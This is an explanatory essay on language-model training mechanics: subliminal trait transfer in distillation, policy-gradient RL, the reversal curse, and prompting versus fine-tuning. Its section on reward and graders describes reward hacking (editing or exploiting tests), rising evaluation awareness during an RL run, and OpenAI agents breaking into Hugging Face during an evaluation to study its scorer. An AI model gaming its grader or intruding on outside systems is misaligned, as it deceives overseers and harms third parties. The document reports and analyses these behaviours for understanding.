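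Gradient descent explains the simplest case. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights, and suppose the teacher's training has moved it to $\theta_0 + \delta$. The student, still at $\theta_0$, learns to match the teacher's outputs on some unrelated input $x$. Let $J$ be the matrix of rates at which those outputs change with each weight. If $\delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, then changes the student's weights by

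$$\Delta = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta$$

To see whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, take the dot product with $\delta$:

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The result is positive unless the teacher's training left its outputs on $x$ unchanged. If the teacher's move was itself one gradient step on a loss $L_T$, so that $\delta = -\epsilon\nabla L_T$, the student's step changes that loss by about

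$$\nabla L_T \cdot \Delta = -\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,\|J\delta\|^2$$

This can never be positive, so learning to imitate the teacher on $x$ also makes the student slightly better at the teacher's original task, or at least no worse, even though $x$ is unrelated to that task.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$. Its visible output is $a+b$, and a hidden trait depends only on $a$. Teacher and student both start with $a=b=0$, and the teacher's training raises $a$ to 0.2. The student is then trained to match the teacher's visible output, which is 0.2 while its own is 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step raises both of the student's weights by 0.1, which gives it half of the teacher's trait. Suppose another student starts with $a=0$ and $b=0.5$. Its visible output of 0.5 is higher than the teacher's, so one step at the same learning rate lowers both weights by 0.15 and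 moves its trait away from the teacher's.

The derivation assumes that the teacher and student start from the same parameters, that the teacher changes only slightly, and that the student takes one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the result is local. A larger change in the teacher at first gives the student a clearer signal, but the student may recover a smaller share of that change over many steps.

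Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested subliminal learning over a full training run. They used small image classifiers with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) calls the extra outputs ghost outputs and notes that they interact with the digit outputs only through the network's shared layers. One classifier, the teacher, learned to classify digits. Another, the student, was trained only on random noise to match the teacher's three extra outputs.

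Across 100 runs, the students classified 55% of real digits correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The gradient for matching the teacher and the gradient for classifying digits pointed in slightly similar directions on 78% of steps. Their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, but small effects in a consistent direction add up. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the similarity between the gradients caused the transfer in these networks. A proposed defence, which keeps the student's outputs close to the original model's early in training, reduced accuracy only to 49%.

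### Subliminal learning in language models

The owl-loving teacher does not fit the derivation exactly, because it has the same weights as the student and differs only in its instructions. Blank and colleagues found that the instructions act much like a steering vector. Adding such a vector is equivalent to changing a bias, which is a kind of weight, so the teacher behaves roughly as if its weights had shifted slightly from those it shares with the student.

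The researchers measured the average change that the instructions caused in the teacher's activations, and the average change that fine-tuning caused in the student's. These two vectors became closely aligned during training. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector while it was producing its numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. When they gave the teacher the vector without the instructions, the trait still transferred. Restoring the original model's values along the student's vector removed more than half of the student's new preference, so that vector explains much of the behaviour but perhaps not all of it.

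Blank and colleagues could also predict which traits would transfer. Across 16 animals, the student usually acquired a preference if adding the teacher's vector to the original model produced that preference. For four animals, including frogs and giraffes, adding the vector did not produce the preference, and the student did not acquire it. Even random vectors affected the student's activations, although they represented no trait that the student could show.

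The numbers carry a signal because the vector slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to produce. Another model represents concepts differently, so its own owl vector would affect numbers differently and would not help it predict the data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares the teacher to a random network that scrambles a bias into a pattern without recognisable meaning. On this view, only a student with the same weights can recover the bias from the pattern, which would also explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal.

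The effect also depends on the training method. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, traits transferred with low-rank updates (LoRA) but not when training changed all the weights, and they did not transfer with plain gradient descent. The derivation guarantees that a step has some component in the teacher's direction, but that component can be too small to matter. Blank and colleagues found that a few LoRA weights had very large gradients, which obscured the signal under plain gradient descent. Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately, kept those weights from dominating.

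When developers train one model on another's outputs, checking the data for harmful content may not stop a harmful trait from passing to the student model. Comparing the student's activations before and after training could still reveal the change. Minder and colleagues studied a model that had learned a preference for cats from numbers alone, and GPT-5 identified the preference from the activation differences without questioning the model.

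## What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own responses instead of chosen examples. The reward for each response may come from a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. For mathematics and programming, developers often use a verifiable reward instead, which a program computes by comparing the final answer with the correct one or running the code against tests.

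### The policy-gradient update

The aim is to raise the expected reward. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $R(y)$ be the reward for that response. The gradient of $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $\ln p$, so the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,R(y) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,R(y)\,\nabla \ln p(y \mid x)$$

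The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, so developers can estimate it by sampling some. For each sampled response, the weights $\theta$ change by

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \eta\,\bigl(R(y) - b\bigr)\,\nabla \ln p(y \mid x)$$

The baseline $b$ is often the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. Subtracting it makes the gradient estimate less noisy. The update makes responses that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely. If $R(y) - b$ were fixed at 1 and the responses came from an outside source, this would be supervised fine-tuning.

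If two of eight sampled answers are right and earn a reward of 1, the baseline is 0.25. The right answers then get a weight of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

Reinforcement learning doesn't directly reinforce outputs that the model never samples. With 64 samples per prompt, a right answer with a probability of 1% turns up at least once 47% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.1% turns up 6% of the time. An answer that hasn't been sampled can still become more likely, because all prompts share the same weights. For example, a step that earns reward on easy problems may become more common on hard ones, until the model samples its first success there.

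### RL's Razor

A model that learns from its own samples tends to stay close to where it started. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that this is why models forget less with RL than with supervised fine-tuning.

They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. For each task, they trained dozens of models with different settings, using the same prompts for both methods, and then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks. Among models with the same accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all their earlier performance, while the fine-tuned models lost much more. The difference was largest for mathematics. A robot-control model showed a similar pattern.

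To see why, suppose a question has two right answers, B and C, and a base model gives B with probability 0.4, C with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.5. Many new distributions would make the model always right. The first KL column below shows how far each is from the base model, using $\sum_y p_{\text{new}}(y) \ln \left(p_{\text{new}}(y)/p_{\text{base}}(y)\right)$.

| Training target | Wrong | B | C | KL, new to base | KL, base to new |
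|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers in proportion | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 | 1.83 |
| C alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 | 3.20 |

Keeping the right answers in their original proportions doubles both probabilities, so the divergence is $\ln 2 = 0.69$. Training on C alone multiplies the probability of C by ten, so the divergence is $\ln 10 = 2.30$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the proportional solution always has the smallest divergence of this kind. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match its examples, which could all be C if the person who wrote them preferred it.

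The last column swaps the two distributions, which gives the version that best predicted forgetting, and the order is the same. The value would be infinite if an answer the base model can give had zero probability, so each discarded answer keeps a 1% probability here.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the link in a small network that had learned to classify both digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any even digit as a correct answer for an even image and any odd digit for an odd image. Across training with RL and fine-tuning on two sets of labels, the KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of weight change explained 34 to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

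The advantage does not depend on the RL algorithm itself. When the researchers chose fine-tuning labels that kept the digit network as close as possible to its starting point, it forgot less than with RL. In the language model, the advantage came from learning from its own samples. Training only on the correct samples, with no penalty for wrong ones, preserved earlier skills about as well as ordinary RL, while a method that penalised another model's wrong answers did not.

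The mathematical result is less certain to hold for real networks, because it assumes that each round of training fits the reweighted answers exactly, within a family of distributions that neural networks do not generally form. If each answer in the example has its own logit, the policy gradient is 0.20 for B and 0.05 for C, because the model samples B more often. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises the ratio of B's probability to C's from 4 to about 4.6. RL can therefore favour common right answers over rare ones even when both earn the same reward.

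### How many weights change

Small changes in output might come from changing only a small fraction of a model's weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after RL and found that 68.5 to 96.0% of the weights had not changed, compared with only 6 to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. The weights that RL did change were spread across nearly all layers. When the researchers retrained two models and let only those weights change, the results were almost the same as with full training.

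Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually run in bfloat16, a number format with about two to three significant decimal digits, which cannot record a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's value. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each RL step, yet about 99% of the stored values stay the same. With a typical learning rate, the Adam optimiser moves each weight by about 0.000003 per step. A weight of 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.00008 before its bfloat16 value changes, which takes about 26 steps in the same direction. Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which these small steps can add up.

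Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a more precise format, float32. The models performed just as well, and the sparsity disappeared.

Rounding doesn't explain where the visible changes occur. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a test that allows for bfloat16's uneven spacing and found 36 to 92% of weights unchanged after RL, still far more than after supervised fine-tuning. Five RL runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. In one layer, the overlap was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. The extra overlap disappeared when the researchers rotated the weight matrices without changing what the model computed, which suggests that the pretrained weights help determine where RL makes its changes.

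The choice of optimiser also greatly affects how many weights change. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with either AdamW or plain gradient descent. AdamW changed about 9% of the weights and plain gradient descent about 0.01%, but the resulting models had similar average test scores, 69.5% and 70.0% respectively. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has learned.

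### New abilities or better odds

RL clearly makes models more likely to solve a problem on the first try. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets them solve problems they couldn't solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try has a $1-(1-p)^k$ chance of solving it at least once in $k$ tries.

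Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time before reinforcement learning. Afterward, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| Tries per problem | Starting model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL models did better with one try, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. The starting models also assigned fairly high probability to the RL models' reasoning. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL made existing solutions easier to sample but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Training on a stronger model's outputs, by contrast, could add new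 reasoning patterns.

Lucky guesses could inflate the starting models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems the models had solved. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming scores, because an answer has to pass every test.

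The result does not hold for every task. *AuXSpec* (2026) used RL to train a model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. After 256 tries, the RL model had solved 96.3% of the problems and its fine-tuned starting model 85.7%. The RL model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap had narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 tries, so it might have narrowed further with more. But the starting model solved fewer problems with 256 tries than the RL model did with eight.

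Longer training may also matter. *AuXSpec* cites work by Liu and colleagues in which prolonged RL expanded the set of solvable problems, especially where the starting model was weak. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for curriculum training, which typically moves from easier to harder problems. Both claims are plausible because the policy gradient reinforces early successes, which can make a harder solution common enough to be sampled and reinforced too.

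*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) found little sign of such expansion in 20 released RL models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Yang sampled eight answers per problem and divided each model's first-try gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit, answering correctly more often when it finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished but got wrong all eight times. The third part, after subtracting the reverse cases, added at most 2.1 points on any of four test sets. When the token limit was tight, most of the change came from finishing in time. For ProRL v2, a model from the prolonged-training work, finishing in time accounted for the whole gain on physics at its training limit of about 8,000 tokens.

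Yang's starting models had already learned long reasoning from stronger models, which may have left less for RL to add. Eight samples are also too few to show that a model cannot solve a problem. Still, the study shows that an improved score on the first try is weak evidence of a new ability. In Yang's own training run, reward improved performance on a physics problem only after the model had sampled a correct solution to it.

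Together, these studies suggest that RL mainly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find, and sometimes extends what it can do in practice. Whether such an extension counts as a new ability depends partly on how many tries the model is allowed. If the starting model would produce a solution once in a million tries, that solution is in its distribution, but few users would ever see it. The studies tested open models, so they cannot establish what longer RL training does in frontier systems.

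### What reasoning models reuse

Pass@k measures behaviour, so even a clear result would not show how the model reaches its answers. Two studies from 2025 examined models' internals. In one, Ward and colleagues found a direction in a base model's activations that made a reasoning model backtrack, or stop and reconsider an earlier step. The same direction did not make the base model backtrack. The representation therefore existed before reasoning training, which seems to have connected it to a new behaviour.

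Venhoff and colleagues used a reasoning model to decide when to apply steering vectors to a base model, and recovered much of the performance gap between the two models without changing the base model's weights. This suggests that the base model could already carry out many reasoning steps and that training had mainly taught the reasoning model when to use them.

These interventions are better evidence of reuse than similar outputs would be. But Ward and colleagues' reasoning model had learned from another model's outputs through supervised fine-tuning, so their result is not direct evidence about RL. A model that reuses old steps can still gain new abilities, because it can combine them into a solution it would almost never have produced before.

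### How reward can direct a model towards its grader

The policy gradient reinforces whatever helps an output score well, including reasoning about how the grader works. Suppose a model reasons about the grader in 10% of its responses, and those responses earn the reward 80% of the time, while the others earn it 40% of the time. In an idealised method that keeps only the rewarded responses and trains the model to match them exactly, the odds of reasoning about the grader double each round.

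| Round | Responses that consider the grader | Responses that earn the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 44% |
| 1 | 18% | 47% |
| 2 | 31% | 52% |
| 3 | 47% | 59% |
| 4 | 64% | 66% |
| 5 | 78% | 71% |

Learning what the grader accepts can be harmless, for instance if the model checks which answer format to use. But the model may also learn to edit the tests or exploit a mistake in them. Getting reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking, and in some experiments it has led to broader misalignment. If the grader gives an exploit the same reward as a real solution, the update does not distinguish between them. The update only makes certain outputs more likely, so the model does not need to have reward as a goal.

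If a remark such as "this may be a test" is unrelated to the reward, reinforcement learning on average makes it neither more nor less likely. It can still become more common by chance. A remark that doesn't itself help can also become more common if it often appears alongside reasoning that does.

In September 2025, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental RL run at OpenAI. They measured it by how often the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated. Following one run gives better evidence of a change during training than comparing two unrelated models would, but it does not show that the reward favoured these remarks.

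The figures also cover only what the model wrote. A model might represent a situation as a test without writing that it is one, or write that it is one without acting differently. Researchers could probe activations from early and late in the run to check whether the information became easier to decode, and use interventions to check whether it affects behaviour.

In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

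Training that rewards attention to the grader could produce such behaviour, but the attack alone does not show that it did. METR inferred the agents' aims from behavioural evidence, namely their actions and written reasoning. Researchers would have to run earlier checkpoints in the same evaluation to trace the behaviour to RL, and intervene on the agents' activations to identify the mechanism behind it.

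## The same material learned from a prompt and by fine-tuning

A language model can often do more with a fact in its prompt than with the same fact learned through fine-tuning. Suppose a prompt contains the invented sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". If a user asks who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the model will usually name Hawthorne. If developers instead fine-tune the model on that sentence and leave it out of the prompt, the model may answer correctly when asked what Hawthorne composed, but not when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023).

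### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on facts about invented celebrities. In one group of 30 facts, the name always came before the description, and in another group the description always came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, to help the model learn that such statements can be reversed.

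| Order in training | Accuracy, question in the same order | Accuracy, question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on text that put the name before the description, the model was prompted with the description and gave the right name no more probability than a random one. Other model sizes, more paraphrases and a larger dataset did not help.

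The next-token loss suggests why. The simplest possible language model is a table $W$ in which $W_{ij}$ is the logit for token $j$ after token $i$. If it trains on the text "A B", the derivatives of the loss on B are

$$\frac{\partial \text{Loss}}{\partial W_{Aj}} = p(j \mid A) - [j = B], \qquad \frac{\partial \text{Loss}}{\partial W_{Bj}} = 0$$

where $[j=B]$ is 1 if $j$ is B and 0 otherwise. Learning that B follows A therefore changes nothing about what the model predicts after B. A transformer uses many of the same weights in both directions, so learning one could in principle help with the other, but in these experiments it did not. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) cites an analysis that traced the curse to a similar asymmetry in the weights of trained models. In a prompt, by contrast, the name and the title are both present as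 activations, and attention can read either one.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This evidence is weaker because the researchers could not see GPT-4's training data, which probably mentioned the celebrity first more often.

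### Invented facts by both routes

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two routes more systematically. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, the same documents either in one long prompt or through fine-tuning. Most of the facts used nonsense words, so the model could not have learned them in pretraining. For the largest datasets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents, because longer prompts caused interference. They scored the model by which of several answers it gave the highest probability.

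| Training material | Test | From the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented celebrities, name first | Pick the name that fits a description | Nearly perfect | Near zero |
| 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Pick "glon are less dangerous than femp" over "more dangerous" | Better, by a smaller margin | Worse |
| 69 pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon" | Pick the conclusion "All troff are yomp" | Much better | Above chance |
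| A hierarchy of 110 categories and their properties | Reverse or combine facts | Better | Above chance on reversals |
| The same hierarchy | Infer the properties of a category from its parent category alone | Little better | Poor |

The near-zero score on celebrities is worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four names. The fine-tuned model always chose names it had been trained to produce for other celebrities. It had learned which names to output but not which description each name matched.

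Fine-tuning did better where word associations could help. A model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may link X with Z without following the logic. In the hierarchy, a model trained on "birds include eagles" could infer "eagles are a type of bird" with help from another fact, such as that eagles have wings. The reversal curse is therefore less severe for facts that belong to a larger body of connected knowledge.

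Lampinen and colleagues then used prompting to improve fine-tuning. They prompted a model to write rephrasings and reversals of single sentences, and to draw inferences from one document with the rest of the training set in context. Adding this text to the fine-tuning data brought the celebrity score close to the score from prompting. On the hierarchy, fine-tuning on the expanded data often did better than prompting, though inferring properties from the parent category alone remained hard. All the information in the new sentences was already implicit in the old ones, but a reversal such as "glon are less dangerous than femp" makes the reverse direction a training target, which the original sentence did not.

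Once this text was added, splitting documents into single sentences also helped. The model learns less from a paraphrase when the fact is already in its context. If an earlier sentence has stated the fact, the model may give the next token of the paraphrase a probability of 0.9, so the loss's derivative with respect to that token's logit is only −0.1. If the paraphrase is in a separate document, the probability might be 0.05 and the derivative −0.95.

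### Where the reversal curse stands

Ordinary next-token training still produces the reversal curse. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models had near-zero accuracy when tested in reverse on facts they had seen in only one order, even though they had seen many other facts in both. Training models to fill in hidden words worked better. They did this with BERT-style models, which can read text on both sides of a gap, and with next-token models, which were given a copy of the fact with some words hidden and then had to predict the full sentence.

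| Facts | BERT-style model | Next-token model with hidden words | Either model, name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense things | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

On the last two datasets, the first two columns compare BERT with Gemma 3 4B, so differences between them can't be attributed to the method alone. The last column is more informative, showing that hiding words helped only if the model sometimes had to predict the name from the rest of the fact, as a reversed question requires.

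The models also seemed to store the two directions separately. In both kinds of model, the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe did not reveal a consistent shift that turned one into the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that a non-linear link is still possible.

Other remedies also change the training data or the objective. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping chosen parts such as names intact. They argue that scale alone does not solve the problem because many facts are rare even in trillions of tokens. *Breaking the Reversal Curse* claims that a regularising addition to the training data is enough, even for a one-layer transformer. The reversal curse is also weaker in masked diffusion models.

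However, a model should not reverse every statement. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two halves of a sentence does not always give a valid inverse. For example, "a robin is a bird" does not imply that every bird is a robin.

### Facts that no document states

Fine-tuning can also produce knowledge that no single training document contains. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, call this inductive out-of-context reasoning. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances from known cities to cities identified only by labels such as "City 50337". A distance of 16,900 km from Sydney only places the city somewhere on a large circle, but several distances together identify it as Paris. After training on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities, the model named the right city 56% of the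 time, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning.

In another task, the model trained on the inputs and outputs of 19 unnamed functions, such as $x+14$. It could then often write a function's definition and work out an input from an output. In a third task, it trained on the results of coin flips. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% requires at least 122 flips for 90% confidence. Of the fine-tuned models, 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models gave answer probabilities that were enough to tell the two coins apart.

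Putting the same material in a prompt worked worse than fine-tuning on all five of Treutlein and colleagues' tasks, and GPT-3.5 essentially failed on three of them. But the comparison was uneven, because the prompts held at most 200 examples while fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant ones. Going from 10 to 200 examples in the prompt made little difference, so having fewer examples may not be the main reason the prompts did worse. The researchers also chose the tasks to demonstrate learning by fine-tuning, did not let the model write out reasoning about the prompt, and saw better in-context results with GPT-4 in early tests.

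These successes are compatible with the reversal curse. Making the representation of "City 50337" more like that of Paris lowers the loss on every distance at once, and the model can then use what it already knows about Paris. When a model learns that an invented person composed an invented piece, it has no existing knowledge of either to use. Treutlein and colleagues similarly attribute the success with functions to the model having already learned to invert simple ones in pretraining.

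Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found direct evidence that in many published cases, low-rank fine-tuning had in effect added a constant steering vector that pushed the model towards a general concept. Training such a vector directly, without changing the weights, produced the same kind of generalisation.

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models could also describe behaviour they had acquired through fine-tuning, although no training example described it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that produces this effect. They trained models to take risky bets, write insecure code, or lead someone to say a particular word. The table shows how often the models' answers about themselves matched the trained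 behaviour.

| Trained behaviour | Rank-one update to one layer | Larger updates to all layers | One trained steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky bets | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 85% | 82% | 87% |
| Making someone say "ring" | 66% | 72% | 66% |
| Making someone say "spring" | 56% | 68% | 61% |

Bozoukov and colleagues call the ability behavioural self-awareness, but a model could show it without examining its own behaviour. A vector that makes ideas of risk more prominent could lead a model both to choose risky bets and to answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. The vectors for risk and insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and neither worked well for the other behaviour, so the results showed no sign of a general mechanism for self-description.

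### Inside the model

A model can reach similar accuracy from a prompt and from fine-tuning, but with different activations. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 with the meaningless labels "Baz" and "Rud". A straight line through the grid of possible pairs separated the two labels. The model received the same examples in the same order, up to 200 per label, either in a prompt or through fine-tuning, and reached similar accuracy on all 10,000 pairs both ways.

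With the examples in the prompt, the model tended to give the same label to pairs that shared a number with an example. It also favoured boundaries near the diagonal, as if the question were which number was larger. Its boundary was too steep when the true one was at 30 degrees and too shallow when the true one was at 60 degrees. The Bayesian account of in-context learning would predict this bias if comparing numbers was a common task in pretraining. The bias towards the diagonal was weaker with fine-tuning.

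The order of the examples could matter even more. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, the model gave every pair it was then given the label that came next in the pattern, even if the prompt had shown that pair with the other label.

After fine-tuning, activations in the middle layers clustered in opposite directions for the two labels. When the examples were in the prompt instead, the activations still reflected the particular numbers. Low-rank updates weakened the clustering but did not remove it. Qwen3-8B showed the same contrast between fine-tuning and prompting.

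Confavreux and colleagues describe this as suppressing features the task does not need. Their measure, cosine similarity, cannot show that the information is gone. Suppose two inputs with the same label have activations (3, 1, 1) and (−1, 3, 1), where the last entry represents the label. Their similarity is 0.09. If fine-tuning multiplies the label entry by ten and leaves the other two unchanged, the similarity rises to 0.91.

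The clustering might explain why fine-tuned models sometimes generalise less well, but the evidence is correlational. In this task, models generalised about equally well whether they learned from a prompt or by fine-tuning. Researchers could test the idea by preventing the clustering during training and checking whether the model then does better on new kinds of question.

Doimo, Serra and colleagues had earlier found a similar contrast on a question-answering task in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024). They found that examples in the prompt led the first half of the network to organise questions by meaning, while fine-tuning made this structure less clear. In the second half, the fine-tuned model separated the possible answers more sharply.

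*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that a model's activations can encode new meanings from a prompt even when the model cannot use those meanings flexibly. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, partly overcome this limitation.

### Why comparisons disagree

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, blame much of the disagreement on unequal tests. Some studies that favoured fine-tuning used different model sizes or numbers of examples for the two methods. Others favoured prompting but made only one pass through the data when fine-tuning. Public test questions may also have been in the pretraining data.

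To avoid these problems, they used artificial languages. In one, a block of symbols could be "6 5" or "6 4 5", and higher-level rules arranged such blocks into strings. The researchers showed the models valid strings but not the rules, then tested whether a model's loss was lower on new valid strings than on strings with a single error.

They used this comparison because the loss on valid strings alone can mislead. A model that gives valid strings a loss of about 1.2 and invalid strings a loss of about 1.6 has learned more about the rules than one that gives both about 0.9. The score is the chance that a random valid string gets a lower loss than a random invalid one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

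After fine-tuning on enough strings (512, for example), all 18 open models, which had 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, scored above 0.99. With 32 strings in the prompt, average scores ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen. On strings from the same language, most models scored higher with fine-tuning than with prompting, and the gap grew with more examples. Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B came close to their fine-tuned scores from the prompt alone.

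When Ghosh and colleagues changed the rules of the language after training, fine-tuning lost its advantage. Both methods performed about equally, and they did well only on the language closest to the original. But on MNLI, a set of English sentence pairs, they found that fine-tuning was also better outside the training distribution. They attribute this discrepancy to flaws in the dataset, but it could also reflect a real difference between learning the form of a string and understanding what a sentence means.

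The number of examples also affects how prompting and fine-tuning compare in other tasks. Lampinen and colleagues invented a procedure for transforming mathematical expressions and tested models on new combinations of its rules. Prompting worked better when there were few examples, but fine-tuning kept improving as more were added, while prompting changed little.

The choice of model mainly affects learning from the prompt. On some questions in Lampinen and colleagues' tests, including syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini did worse from the prompt than after fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B learned Ghosh and colleagues' language from a prompt better than the newer and larger Llama-3.1-8B did. Unfamiliar words can also make learning from the prompt less effective. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense greatly reduced Gemini's accuracy from the prompt, and tokens that were rare in pretraining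 had a similar effect in the tests with artificial languages.

Which method works better may depend mostly on the test. Fine-tuning does well when the test questions resemble the training examples, as with new strings from the same language. Prompting has a clearer advantage when the model must use a stated fact in reverse or combine it with another fact.

### Training a prompt into the weights

Context distillation tries to keep the effect of a prompt after removing the prompt. The original model, with weights $\theta_0$, answers questions $x$ with some context $c$ in view. A copy with weights $\theta$ learns to give the same answers without it:

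$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{\theta_0}(y \mid c, x)\,\|\,p_{\theta}(y \mid x)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the training questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers sampled from the prompted model has the same aim, because its expected loss differs from this one only by a constant. Adding in-context inferences to fine-tuning data is a closely related method. Lampinen and colleagues also cite Padmanabhan and colleagues, who generate continuations of a text and distil them into a model.

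What the copy learns from the context depends on the training questions. Suppose the context states that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed it, the prompted model gives his name with probability 0.9, and the copy does so with probability 0.0001. If all other answers are grouped together, the divergence on this question is about 8, which is a strong training signal. But if the training questions ask only what Hawthorne composed, the loss doesn't include this gap, and the reversal curse suggests that the gap will remain.

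Even with well-chosen questions, distillation may only approximate the prompt's effect. Dherin and colleagues showed that the weight change equivalent to a given context differs from one query to the next, while distillation has to find a single change that works for all of them. The distilled model no longer needs to process the context, which leaves more room in the prompt and reduces the computation for each answer. However, developers can no longer undo the effect by deleting a sentence from the prompt.

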